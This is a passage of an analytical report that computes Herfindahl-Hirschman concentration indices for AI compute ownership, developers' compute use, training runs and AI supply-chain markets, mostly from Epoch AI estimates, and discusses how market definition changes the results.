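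The last row is a mistake because it squares the share of "Other" as if it were a single owner. "Other" has no common management and cannot set a price. The mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet that squares every line, and it raises the index by two thirds, past the US agencies' threshold of 1,800.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Epoch AI estimates Google's total holding at 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e and Meta's at 1.87 to 2.84 million. Calculating the index once with every company at the bottom of its range and again with every company at the top would give a range that is far too wide and mostly reflects combinations of holdings that cannot occur.

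If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, all of its customers own more than the estimates show, but their shares change little because the world total is also higher. If Nvidia's total is right but Microsoft received fewer chips than estimated, at least one other customer must have received more. Because errors in the total push all the customers' holdings in the same direction, two companies' ranges can overlap even when one almost certainly owns more than the other.

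The estimates for Google show the problem within a single company. Its TPUs come to between 3.07 and 4.55 million H100e, and its Nvidia chips to between 0.95 and 1.58 million. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives 4.02 to 6.13 million. The simulation gives a narrower range, 4.25 to 5.85 million, because both parts are unlikely to be at their extremes together. This range depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the two parts vary independently. Epoch AI acknowledges that they could move together, if it has misjudged Google's purchases generally, or in opposite directions, if Google bought TPUs in place of Nvidia chips.

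The index is more sensitive to the TPU estimate than to anything else in the data. If only the number of TPUs changes, and the world total changes with it, the HHI ranges from 1,160 to 1,348. Mistakenly keeping the world total at 20 million would make the range twice as wide, from 1,085 to 1,461.

Errors in Nvidia's estimated sales affect the index less than errors in the estimate of Google's TPUs, although Nvidia has supplied well over three times as much compute. If Nvidia's sales were 10% higher than estimated and every customer's holding of Nvidia chips rose by the same proportion, the index would fall by about 20 points. If Google had 10% more TPUs, the index would rise by nearly 50 points. The effect is smaller for Nvidia because its chips are spread across almost every owner, while all the TPUs belong to Google, the largest owner.

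Microsoft is a useful test of errors in the division. Epoch AI also tried estimating its Nvidia purchases directly from its capital spending, which gave about 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 instead of 21%. If Microsoft's whole holding were smaller in proportion, it would be 3.0 million H100e instead of 3.5 million. The effect depends on who has the other 0.5 million:

- If small owners have it, the index falls to 1,158.
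- If Meta has it, the index falls to 1,220.
- If Google has it, the index rises to 1,289.

Calculating the HHI in every simulated draw and then taking percentiles would give a proper range, which is feasible because Epoch AI publishes its code. For now, combining the high TPU figure with the most concentrated split of the residual that the Oracle ceiling allows would give an HHI of about 1,480. Errors would have to be much larger than the published ranges suggest to bring the HHI for ownership by company near 1,800.

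### Chips sold or chips running

Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor books the revenue, but for xAI it uses the capacity of working data centers. The published shares therefore mix chips sold with chips in operation.

Counting only the chips that are running would not change any owner's share if every owner ran the same proportion of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that proportion at 69% for Google and 74% for Meta. Assuming 70% for the other owners gives an HHI of 1,229, practically the same as before.

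The result changes if small owners install chips faster than hyperscalers. About 781,000 of CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e, or 92%, were running at the end of 2025. If the whole residual matched that rate, the five hyperscalers would have 65% of running compute, and the index would be about 1,035. This is an extreme case because CoreWeave is unusually quick, having cut its installation time from about three months to weeks. But it suggests that figures based on sales may somewhat overstate the hyperscalers' share of usable compute. Direct evidence on installation times is scarce.

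### Peak operations or electrical power

Chip ownership can also be measured in megawatts, which is sensible where power supply limits what an owner can run. Epoch AI's estimates imply that one megawatt of power for computing equipment supports roughly 945 H100e of a recent mix of Nvidia chips, 1,009 of TPUs or 754 of Trainium2.

Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes most of Amazon's compute to Nvidia and knows of no major purchases by Amazon of AMD's AI chips, although Network World describes Amazon's chips other than Trainium2 as AMD chips. Treating everything other than TPUs and Trainium2 as Nvidia's recent mix gives a world total of about 21 gigawatts. Google's share falls from 25% to 23.8%, Amazon's rises from 12.5% to 13.7%, and the HHI is 1,212.

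The choice of unit therefore makes little difference here, although both measures describe capacity on paper.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. More recent evidence also points to substantial smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

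Counting these chips as Chinese hardly affects an index of companies. They are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, and Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud firms, so this only moves them within the residual. If a single unknown buyer had all 660,000, it would add only 11 points. At the top of the range, a single buyer would have 8% of the world's compute and add 64 points, but the smuggling cases on record involve several separate channels. How the chips are counted matters much more in an index of countries, where all Chinese holdings count together.

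### Changes since 2025

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its CR5 calculation because the figures were not final. Sales data cover a later period and suggest that the shares for the end of 2025 are already out of date. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The third-quarter shipments equal more than half of the TPU compute that Google owned at the end of 2025.

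Only part of this belongs in Google's holding, because Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, to own rather than rent. Broadcom planned to supply it with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. If Broadcom delivers them all, Anthropic will own more compute than Oracle did at the end of 2025. Assigning every TPU to Google, which was safe through 2025, would then overstate the largest share in the index.

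## Computing the index for developers' compute use and training runs

An index of users can be quite different from an index of owners. OpenAI owns very few chips but probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (September 2026) estimates all the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. It omits Chinese developers for now because Epoch AI knows the American industry better, but Epoch AI believes these five had more compute than any other developers.

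| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.1% |
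| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 30.6% |
| HHI | | | 2,219 | 208 |

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's sales, and divides the power among those types according to what each draws in a server. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely, or also includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power.

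Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic starts from a guess by OpenAI, a rival. In a memo to investors reported by Quartz (2026), OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and argued that its own infrastructure gave it a lasting lead. Because OpenAI had an obvious reason to guess low, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newer chips.

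Anthropic's spending seems to point to a smaller fleet than its power capacity does. Its prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is 45% of OpenAI's cloud bill, whereas Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, when it would count fully towards the December total but add little to the annual bill. The prospectus supports this explanation, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports spending of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $5 billion for the second half. OpenAI's spending also rose during 2025, so late growth may not explain the whole gap. This uncertainty barely affects the index, because the HHI among the five would be about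 2,300 even if Anthropic had only 45% as much compute as OpenAI.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites, which SpaceX has described in some detail to investors. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e, and using it would lower the HHI by 8 points.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest intervals relative to their medians, because neither parent company publishes how many of its chips its lab uses. For Google, Epoch AI starts with the 3.42 million H100e that the company probably had running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half for research and consumer products. These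 shares average 46%, with a range from 32% to 67%.

Spending figures give the guesses some support. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, and OpenAI's whole research and development budget was $19 billion. This suggests DeepMind's research was on a similar scale to OpenAI's. But even Google's statement about the cloud half is ambiguous, because the company did not say whether it was dividing chips, power or money.

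Meta's laboratory shares the company's chips mainly with recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for users. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory had between 33% and 81% of Meta's running chips, with a median of 52%, and adds a small amount of rented capacity. The evidence includes an offhand podcast remark that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch AI calls this range "pretty rough".

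These wide intervals affect the index only modestly. With DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the HHI among the five would be 2,449. With DeepMind at the bottom, it would be 2,219, the same as at the median, because OpenAI's larger share would offset DeepMind's smaller one. An HHI of 2,219 is therefore consistent with OpenAI and DeepMind using nearly equal amounts of compute, or with OpenAI using 70% more.

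### The five alone and the five in the world

The five developers have an HHI of 2,219, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. Most of that score comes from the number of developers listed, because five equal developers would score 2,000. Their unequal shares add only 219 points. If Epoch AI had found a sixth developer with 500,000 H100e, the index would have been 1,954.

If the total is the 20 million H100e that buyers had received, and the residual is left out of the sum of squares, the HHI for use is 208. The HHI for ownership of the same chips was about 1,240. The HHI for use is much lower because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly rent their chips out to many customers, and because DeepMind uses only part of what Google owns.

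The residual is now 69% of the total, compared with 29% for ownership, so the HHI of 208 leaves out most of the world's compute. Some of the residual is chips awaiting installation. The rest serves smaller developers, Chinese companies, ordinary cloud customers and the parent companies' other businesses. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta's recommenders ran on about 0.8 million H100e and Google's internal work outside DeepMind on about 0.7 million, each more than SpaceXAI's total. Listing those two as separate users would add only about 30 points to the index. If every remaining user were as large as SpaceXAI, the index would be about 419, which is double the original 208 but still low.

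The estimates for the five developers cover only chips in operation. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running worldwide, the five developers used 38% of them, and the index was 325.

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. If installation took two quarters, their share was close to half. Dividing their 6.1 million H100e by the 12 million then running gives 51%, but a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta were running fewer of their own chips. Adjusting both companies' figures for this lowers the combined share to about 47%, with an index of just under 500. Including the capacity on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, would raise the combined share to about half.

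The choice of total also changes which errors matter. When shares are calculated from the five developers' combined total, a larger estimate for DeepMind reduces the other four shares. With a world total of 20 million, those four shares stay the same because the extra chips come out of the residual. The index then rises from 171 at the low end of DeepMind's interval to 308 at the high end, a far larger proportional change than with the five-developer total.

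### Growth since 2025

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in about two and a half years. Using the 16 million total, the two companies contribute 174 points to the index, and doubling both shares would add more than 500 points.

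Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At those rates, Anthropic's compute spending would rise from 45% of OpenAI's in 2025 to 60% in 2026.

The supply of new chips has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI had paid that increase on all its contracts, its compute would have grown slightly more slowly than supply. Anthropic's compute would still have grown faster than supply, so at least Anthropic's share has probably risen.

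A single rental contract can also change the index. If Anthropic's 2026 deal for Colossus 1 had been in force in December 2025, the HHI among the five would have been about 2,360 instead of 2,219.

### Three ways to measure training runs

The size of a developer's fleet does not measure how much compute goes into new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least two thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's share in 2025 was about half, or roughly 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI has weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for the same purposes, so DeepMind may have led in research and development compute even if OpenAI led in total compute.

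A narrower approach looks only at the training runs themselves. There are at least three ways to calculate a developer's share:

- By count, it is the developer's number of runs above some minimum size, divided by everyone's.
- By total FLOP, it is the number of operations in all the developer's runs, divided by the operations in everyone's.
- By largest run, it is the size of the developer's biggest run, divided by the sum of every developer's biggest run.

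Suppose developer A has made one training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, developer B has made four runs of 5×10^25 FLOP each, and developer C has made five runs of 2×10^25 FLOP each.

| Measure | A | B | C | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 10% | 40% | 50% | 4,200 |
| Total FLOP | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 4,688 |
| Largest run | 87.7% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 7,784 |

C leads by count, and A leads by total FLOP and by largest run. A regulator who has to inspect every large model would want the count, since C would create the most work. Total FLOP shows how training resources are divided. The largest run is the best guide to who can build a frontier model, because B cannot turn four medium-sized models into one large one after training them.

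The largest-run measure does not give shares of an actual stock, so the usual formula for mergers fails. If B bought C, the formula 2ab would predict a rise of 62 points. The index would actually rise by 563, to 8,347, because the merged company's largest run would still be 5×10^25 and C's run would drop out of the sum. A would look more dominant after its two rivals merged, even though together they might be able to afford a larger run than either could alone.

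The index based on the number of runs is the most sensitive to the minimum run size. With a minimum of 10^25 FLOP, all ten runs qualify and the HHI is 4,200. Raising the minimum to 3×10^25 FLOP removes C, and the HHI rises to 6,800. At 10^26 FLOP, only A is left and the HHI is 10,000.

### The 33 models on record

In June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Epoch AI's list has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

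The list is a historical record whose newest entries include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, both from May 2025. It omits Grok 4, the largest known run, but still allows a calculation by all three measures, using Epoch AI's FLOP estimates for the 25 models that have one.

| Measure | Models with data | Leader | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 33 | OpenAI | 24% | 1,368 |
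| Total FLOP | 25 | xAI | 39% | 2,336 |
| Largest run | 25 | xAI | 51% | 2,989 |

The pattern resembles the invented case. xAI has only two models, but one of them, Grok-3, used about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, three times as much as any other model on the list.

Only the count is fairly reliable, and even it is incomplete. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thinks were below the threshold but cannot rule out. In the extreme case where all 22 were above it and each came from a different developer not yet on the list, the index by count would fall to 565.

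The other two rows are much less accurate because eight models have no FLOP estimate. Four are Google's and four are OpenAI's, including o1 and o3. Google's calculated share of total FLOP is 5%, which is almost certainly far too low for a company with one of the world's largest compute fleets. If Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had used as much compute as Grok-3, the index by largest run would fall from 2,989 to about 2,620, and Google would tie for the largest run.

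Some of the existing estimates are little better than guesses. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer the FLOP from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, it reasoned from the likely size of earlier Anthropic models and estimated 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP. With the other estimates unchanged, the index by largest run is about 3,470 at the low end of that range and 2,880 at the high end.

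### What the run figures leave out

For models with published details, Epoch AI can calculate the size of a run from the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of data. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its run took

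6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This formula covers only a single pass through the main training data. It excludes the experiments that led to the final design, so it undercounts the compute of a developer that tries many small ideas before one large run. Such experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. For scale, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running at its rated speed, could have completed the Grok 4 run in under two days.

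The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Developers now use this stage to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This avoids counting every small variant, but a developer that puts most of its effort into improving an existing model will look inactive in the count. Epoch AI also did not try to infer training compute for o1 or o3 from their test scores, which are an unreliable guide because reasoning models do better partly by using more compute when they answer.

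A fixed minimum size makes the index by count hard to compare over time. Grok-3's training compute was 46 times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In Epoch AI's main projection, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would put it at nearly 1,000 times the threshold two years after Grok-3. Meanwhile, more and more developers can cross the threshold, so the index may fall even if the same one or two companies make all the largest runs.

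Raising the threshold only delays the problem. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 to 528, depending on investment and how many developers stay near the frontier.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run is better suited to studying the frontier. Epoch AI also counts the models that used more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Cutting the 2025 list at 10% of Grok-3's compute leaves six of the models with compute estimates, from five developers: two from Anthropic and one each from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The index by count is then 2,222 instead of 1,368. The eight models without estimates could change this figure, but the fixed threshold probably makes the frontier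 look less concentrated than it was.

### Shares available now

A researcher can calculate the five developers' shares of total compute for the end of 2025, though with wide margins of error for DeepMind and Meta. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a researcher can also calculate each developer's share of the number of models up to mid-2025. Run sizes can be compared for the few models whose developers publish parameter counts and training data sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but most leading models are not among them.

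Shares by total FLOP or by largest run cannot be credibly calculated for the closed models of 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI said it had "limited data" on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. Stock-market filings have been of limited help. Anthropic's prospectus does not give the company's capacity in gigawatts or a breakdown by chip type, and it describes the company's compute as a single resource shared by all its work.

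The best substitute for run sizes is spending on research and development compute, which includes the experiments and reinforcement learning that run sizes leave out. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, so a comparable figure may become public if the listing goes ahead. Google and Meta have less reason to publish one because their laboratories are parts of much larger companies.

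## How the definition of the market changes the result

Anyone who calculates an index of AI compute has to decide what belongs in the total and who counts as one holder. Competition lawyers call this market definition, and they have a standard test for it because a merger case can depend on what the market includes.

### The hypothetical monopolist test

The Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, describes the hypothetical monopolist test. Investigators imagine that one firm is the only present and future seller of a group of products. They ask whether that firm would probably raise the price of at least one of those products by a small but significant and lasting amount, usually 5%, if the terms of everything outside the group stayed the same. If it would, the group is a market. If the rise would drive away too many buyers, they add the closest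 substitute and repeat the test. Investigators can also test for a worsening of other terms, such as longer delivery times, instead of a price rise.

How many buyers is too many depends on the profit margin. For a price rise t and a margin m, both as fractions of the original price, the rise pays only if the fraction of sales lost is below

t ÷ (t + m)

A 5% price rise stops being profitable for a firm with a 20% margin once it loses 20% of its sales. For a firm with a 70% margin, the threshold is 6.7%, because the firm gives up more profit on each lost sale.

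The test misleads when the starting price is already a monopoly price. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would be unprofitable. At that price, buyers are ready to switch even to poor substitutes, so investigators will wrongly include those substitutes in the market. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case against the chemical company Du Pont. The US Supreme Court held, in a passage quoted by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, that cellophane was interchangeable enough with other materials to be part of a market for flexible packaging. Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, which alone would add about 5,600 points to the HHI of a cellophane market. But cellophane was less than 20% of flexible packaging, so Du Pont had under 15% of the wider market and added less than 225 points to that market's HHI.

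Today's price is usually the right starting point in a merger case, where the authority wants to know whether the deal would make things worse, but it is the wrong one for studying whether a chip designer already has market power.

The 2023 guidelines treat the test as one of several ways to define a market. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, argues that this demotion may weaken merger enforcement. The antitrust lawyer Jonathan Jacobson also regrets the change, because he thinks the test had kept the guidelines consistent since 1982.

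Investigators use the same test to draw geographic boundaries, asking whether a single seller in one region could profitably raise its price or whether buyers would order from elsewhere. AI chips cost little to ship relative to their value, which suggests a world market, but buyers in China cannot lawfully order Nvidia's best chips, however much a local seller charges. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls led to a pause in official Nvidia exports. The Chinese market therefore has a different leader from the world market. However, a market drawn at China's border would leave out the chips that Chinese developers can rent abroad.

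### Whether a TPU competes with an Nvidia GPU

Google's TPU is hard to classify because, until recently, outsiders could use it only through the cloud. *Google pushes its AI chips into rival data centres, challenging Nvidia* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Google had kept TPUs for its own services or offered them selectively through Google Cloud to customers such as Apple.

Suppose one firm controlled all the GPUs that Nvidia and its rivals sell for data centers, and raised their price by 5%. A company that wanted to own its chips could not have bought TPUs instead, because Google was not selling them. A company that rents chips by the hour could have switched, which would put some indirect downward pressure on GPU prices. This pressure is limited because chips are only part of the cost of providing an hour of computing. *Artificial Intelligence* cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make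 up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data center, so a 5% rise in chip prices would raise the hourly cost by at most 3%.

Few renters would rewrite their software to avoid a 3% price increase. Most developers have learned CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving to TPUs takes work. According to TechSpot's *Google is spending billions to turn its TPU chips into a real challenger to Nvidia*, the trading firm Citadel Securities runs important workloads on TPUs at 30% lower cost. If other companies could make similar savings but have stayed with Nvidia, then either they could not get TPUs or switching would cost them more than it saved. Either way, a further 3% would probably not make them switch. The 30% figure comes from a longtime Google Cloud customer and covers selected workloads, so other companies may save less.

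Anthropic's use of several kinds of chips supports the opposite view. It trains models on TPUs and also uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so it can move work between them much more easily than most customers. A few customers of that size might be enough to make a price rise unprofitable, because a seller with high margins loses a lot of profit on each lost sale. But their willingness to switch at today's prices could also mean that Nvidia's prices are already high, as in the cellophane case.

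Google's own use of TPUs also matters because it reduces the number of GPUs Google needs to buy, and Google could in principle sell more TPUs to outsiders if GPU prices rose. However, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2026 that the first priority was to allocate what Google needs to compete at the frontier.

Through 2025, Google's TPU was outside the market for buying AI chips but inside the market for renting compute, at least for customers whose software could run on both TPUs and other AI chips. The TPU is now entering the first market too. Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports that Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Google still keeps most of them for itself and its cloud.

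Measured concentration depends heavily on whether the market includes chips that their designers supplied mainly through their own data centers and clouds. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, lists Nvidia at 2.96 million H100 equivalents, Google at 976,000, AMD at 226,000, Amazon at 221,000 and Huawei at 132,000. Excluding Google and Amazon, which mainly supplied their chips this way, raises Nvidia's share from about 65.5% to 89% and the HHI from about 4,820 to about 8,020.

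Differences in how the market is defined explain much of the disagreement about Nvidia's share. TechSpot puts it above 90%. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that European Commission investigations found a share of more than 80 to 90% in a market for data-center GPUs that excludes TPUs. Excluding TPUs treats them as no substitute for GPUs, while measuring all chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) treats the two as interchangeable at a fixed rate. Epoch AI cautions that this conversion is most accurate for training.

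### Regrouping one stock of chips

Buyers had received 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If each company counts as a separate owner, the HHI for this compute is about 1,240. The five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, so if they count as one owner, the HHI is at least 71², or about 5,040.

Grouping alone adds about 3,800 of those points, the sum of the 2ab terms for every pair of hyperscalers, as if all five had merged. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for cloud customers, so an economist would need evidence of collusion before treating them as one seller. Someone studying whether American technology companies could jointly resist a government might have better reasons to group them, but would still have to show that they would act together.

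Grouping compute by the owner's country gives a higher HHI. American companies own at least 79%, counting only the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla, and Chinese companies own just over 5%. The HHI is therefore at least 6,240. If all the remaining owners were American too, it would be about 9,050. Counting the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as Chinese would raise the lower figure by about 44 points, four times the most that these chips could add to the HHI by company.

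When the market is divided by chip designer, Nvidia has about 65% of cumulative capacity and Google about 18%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's sales data. The squares of these two shares add up to about 4,550. The other designers have the remaining 17% between them, so the index can be at most about 4,840.

A designer's share of the stock of AI chips partly reflects old sales. Nvidia has little control over a chip it sold last year, apart from software and support, but it decides who gets the next delivery. Quarterly shipments are therefore a better measure of a designer's power. For owners, the whole stock is the right total, because they control both old and new chips.

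### The supply chain on one scale

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint by the economist Piyush Akimitsu, calculates the HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain, from AI models back to minerals. It concludes that concentration is modest downstream, among the companies that make models and run clouds, and severe upstream, among the suppliers of physical inputs. Competition authorities have little power over foreign refineries or a single foreign toolmaker, so Akimitsu expects governments to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead.

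The lowest figure is an HHI of about 490 for AI developers, based on their shares of the number of frontier models in 2025. This is equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. The count uses Epoch AI data and gives a minor release the same weight as the largest training run of the year. The sample of 164 models is also much broader than Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, for which the same method gives 1,368.

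Grouping the models by their developers' countries raises the index to 5,539 in 2026. This figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models, released through July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries would produce it, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200. The 2025 figures are more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations 68, which gives an HHI of at least 4,040. Weighting the models equally affects this result too, since Chinese companies made 48% of the models but owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

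Some models have developers in more than one country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts such a model once for each country, while Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides its training compute equally among them. Suppose there are six American models, two Chinese models and two joint American-British models, all trained with the same amount of compute. Counting the joint models once for each country gives the United States 8, China 2 and Britain 2, for an HHI of 5,000. Dividing them equally gives 7, 2 and 1, for an HHI of 5,400.

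*Artificial Intelligence* reports an HHI of 1,149 for the use of models, based on one day's data (20 July 2026) from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. The leading provider had 19%, and every other provider had less than 16%. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from a developer. Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had about 66% of the activity, which may reflect who uses OpenRouter more than the world market. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered OpenRouter as a source but rejected it because they found its users and models too limited and its figures skewed towards models that customers cannot reach through another service.

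The HHI for cloud providers is 1,410, based on Synergy Research Group's estimates of 2025 revenue. It covers all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting, but leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use themselves. It is close to the HHI of 1,240 for chip ownership partly by chance, since Amazon has the most cloud revenue but Google owns twice as much AI compute as Amazon.

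Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, has an HHI of 8,100, which is the square of TSMC's 90% share as estimated by the analyst firm TrendForce. If a single competitor held the other 10%, the HHI would rise only to 8,200. The paper labels the market "CoWoS", TSMC's name for its own process. TSMC would hold nearly all of a market defined that way, so the 90% estimate depends on which rival processes TrendForce included.

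### Whether the downstream figures are too low

The difference in concentration between upstream and downstream markets comes partly from a change of unit, because *Artificial Intelligence* measures clouds by company and minerals by country. Cobalt refining scores 6,241 by country, with China at 79%. Ownership of AI chips, also measured by country, scores at least 6,240, so it is at least about as concentrated. The index also does not rise at every step upstream, because copper mining scores 1,206, lower than clouds.

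The paper's broad definition of the cloud market makes the contrast between upstream and downstream look larger than it really is, because it lowers the downstream figure. The paper says it makes the contrast look smaller. The paper also leaves the residual unsquared, which matters little in packaging, where this leaves out at most 100 points, but may matter more in a market with a large residual.

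The concentration of a narrower market for rented AI compute can be estimated from Epoch AI's ownership figures by leaving out Meta, xAI, Tesla and Chinese owners, and counting only the half of Google's chips that serves its cloud. Microsoft then has 3.5 million H100e, Google and Amazon 2.5 million each, Oracle 1 million and CoreWeave 0.85 million, while other owners have roughly 3.2 million. If many tiny clouds rent out all of those other chips, the HHI is about 1,440. If none of them is for rent, it is about 2,470. The estimate treats all of Microsoft's and Amazon's chips as rentable, although both companies use some themselves. Still, the range crosses the US agencies' threshold of 1,800, so the paper's claim that the cloud layer falls below that line may not hold for AI compute.

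The paper's conclusion is strongest for packaging and for the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML is the only maker of those machines, which gives an HHI of 10,000. The HHIs for packaging and for these machines both measure concentration among companies, and no plausible correction to the cloud data would bring the cloud HHI close to either.

The hypothetical monopolist test also supports treating some minerals as separate markets. *Artificial Intelligence* shows that an input's price affects the cost of a product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, which is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If gallium made up 0.1% of that cost, a 5% rise in its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.005%. Chip makers would keep buying, so a monopolist would profit from the rise, and gallium passes the test as a market of its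 own.

But by the same arithmetic, expensive gallium would do chip makers little harm. Losing the supply altogether is a greater risk to them, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. A market can therefore easily pass an economic test and still matter mainly for political reasons.

According to the paper, this kind of concentration comes more from investment than from geology. Measuring only reserves would miss much of China's leverage, because China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite. The HHI by country rises from 1,833 for graphite reserves to 8,649 for processing.

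### Downloads of open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration among open-weight models using 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Old models still receive many automatic downloads from software that hardly uses them, so in their main analysis they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

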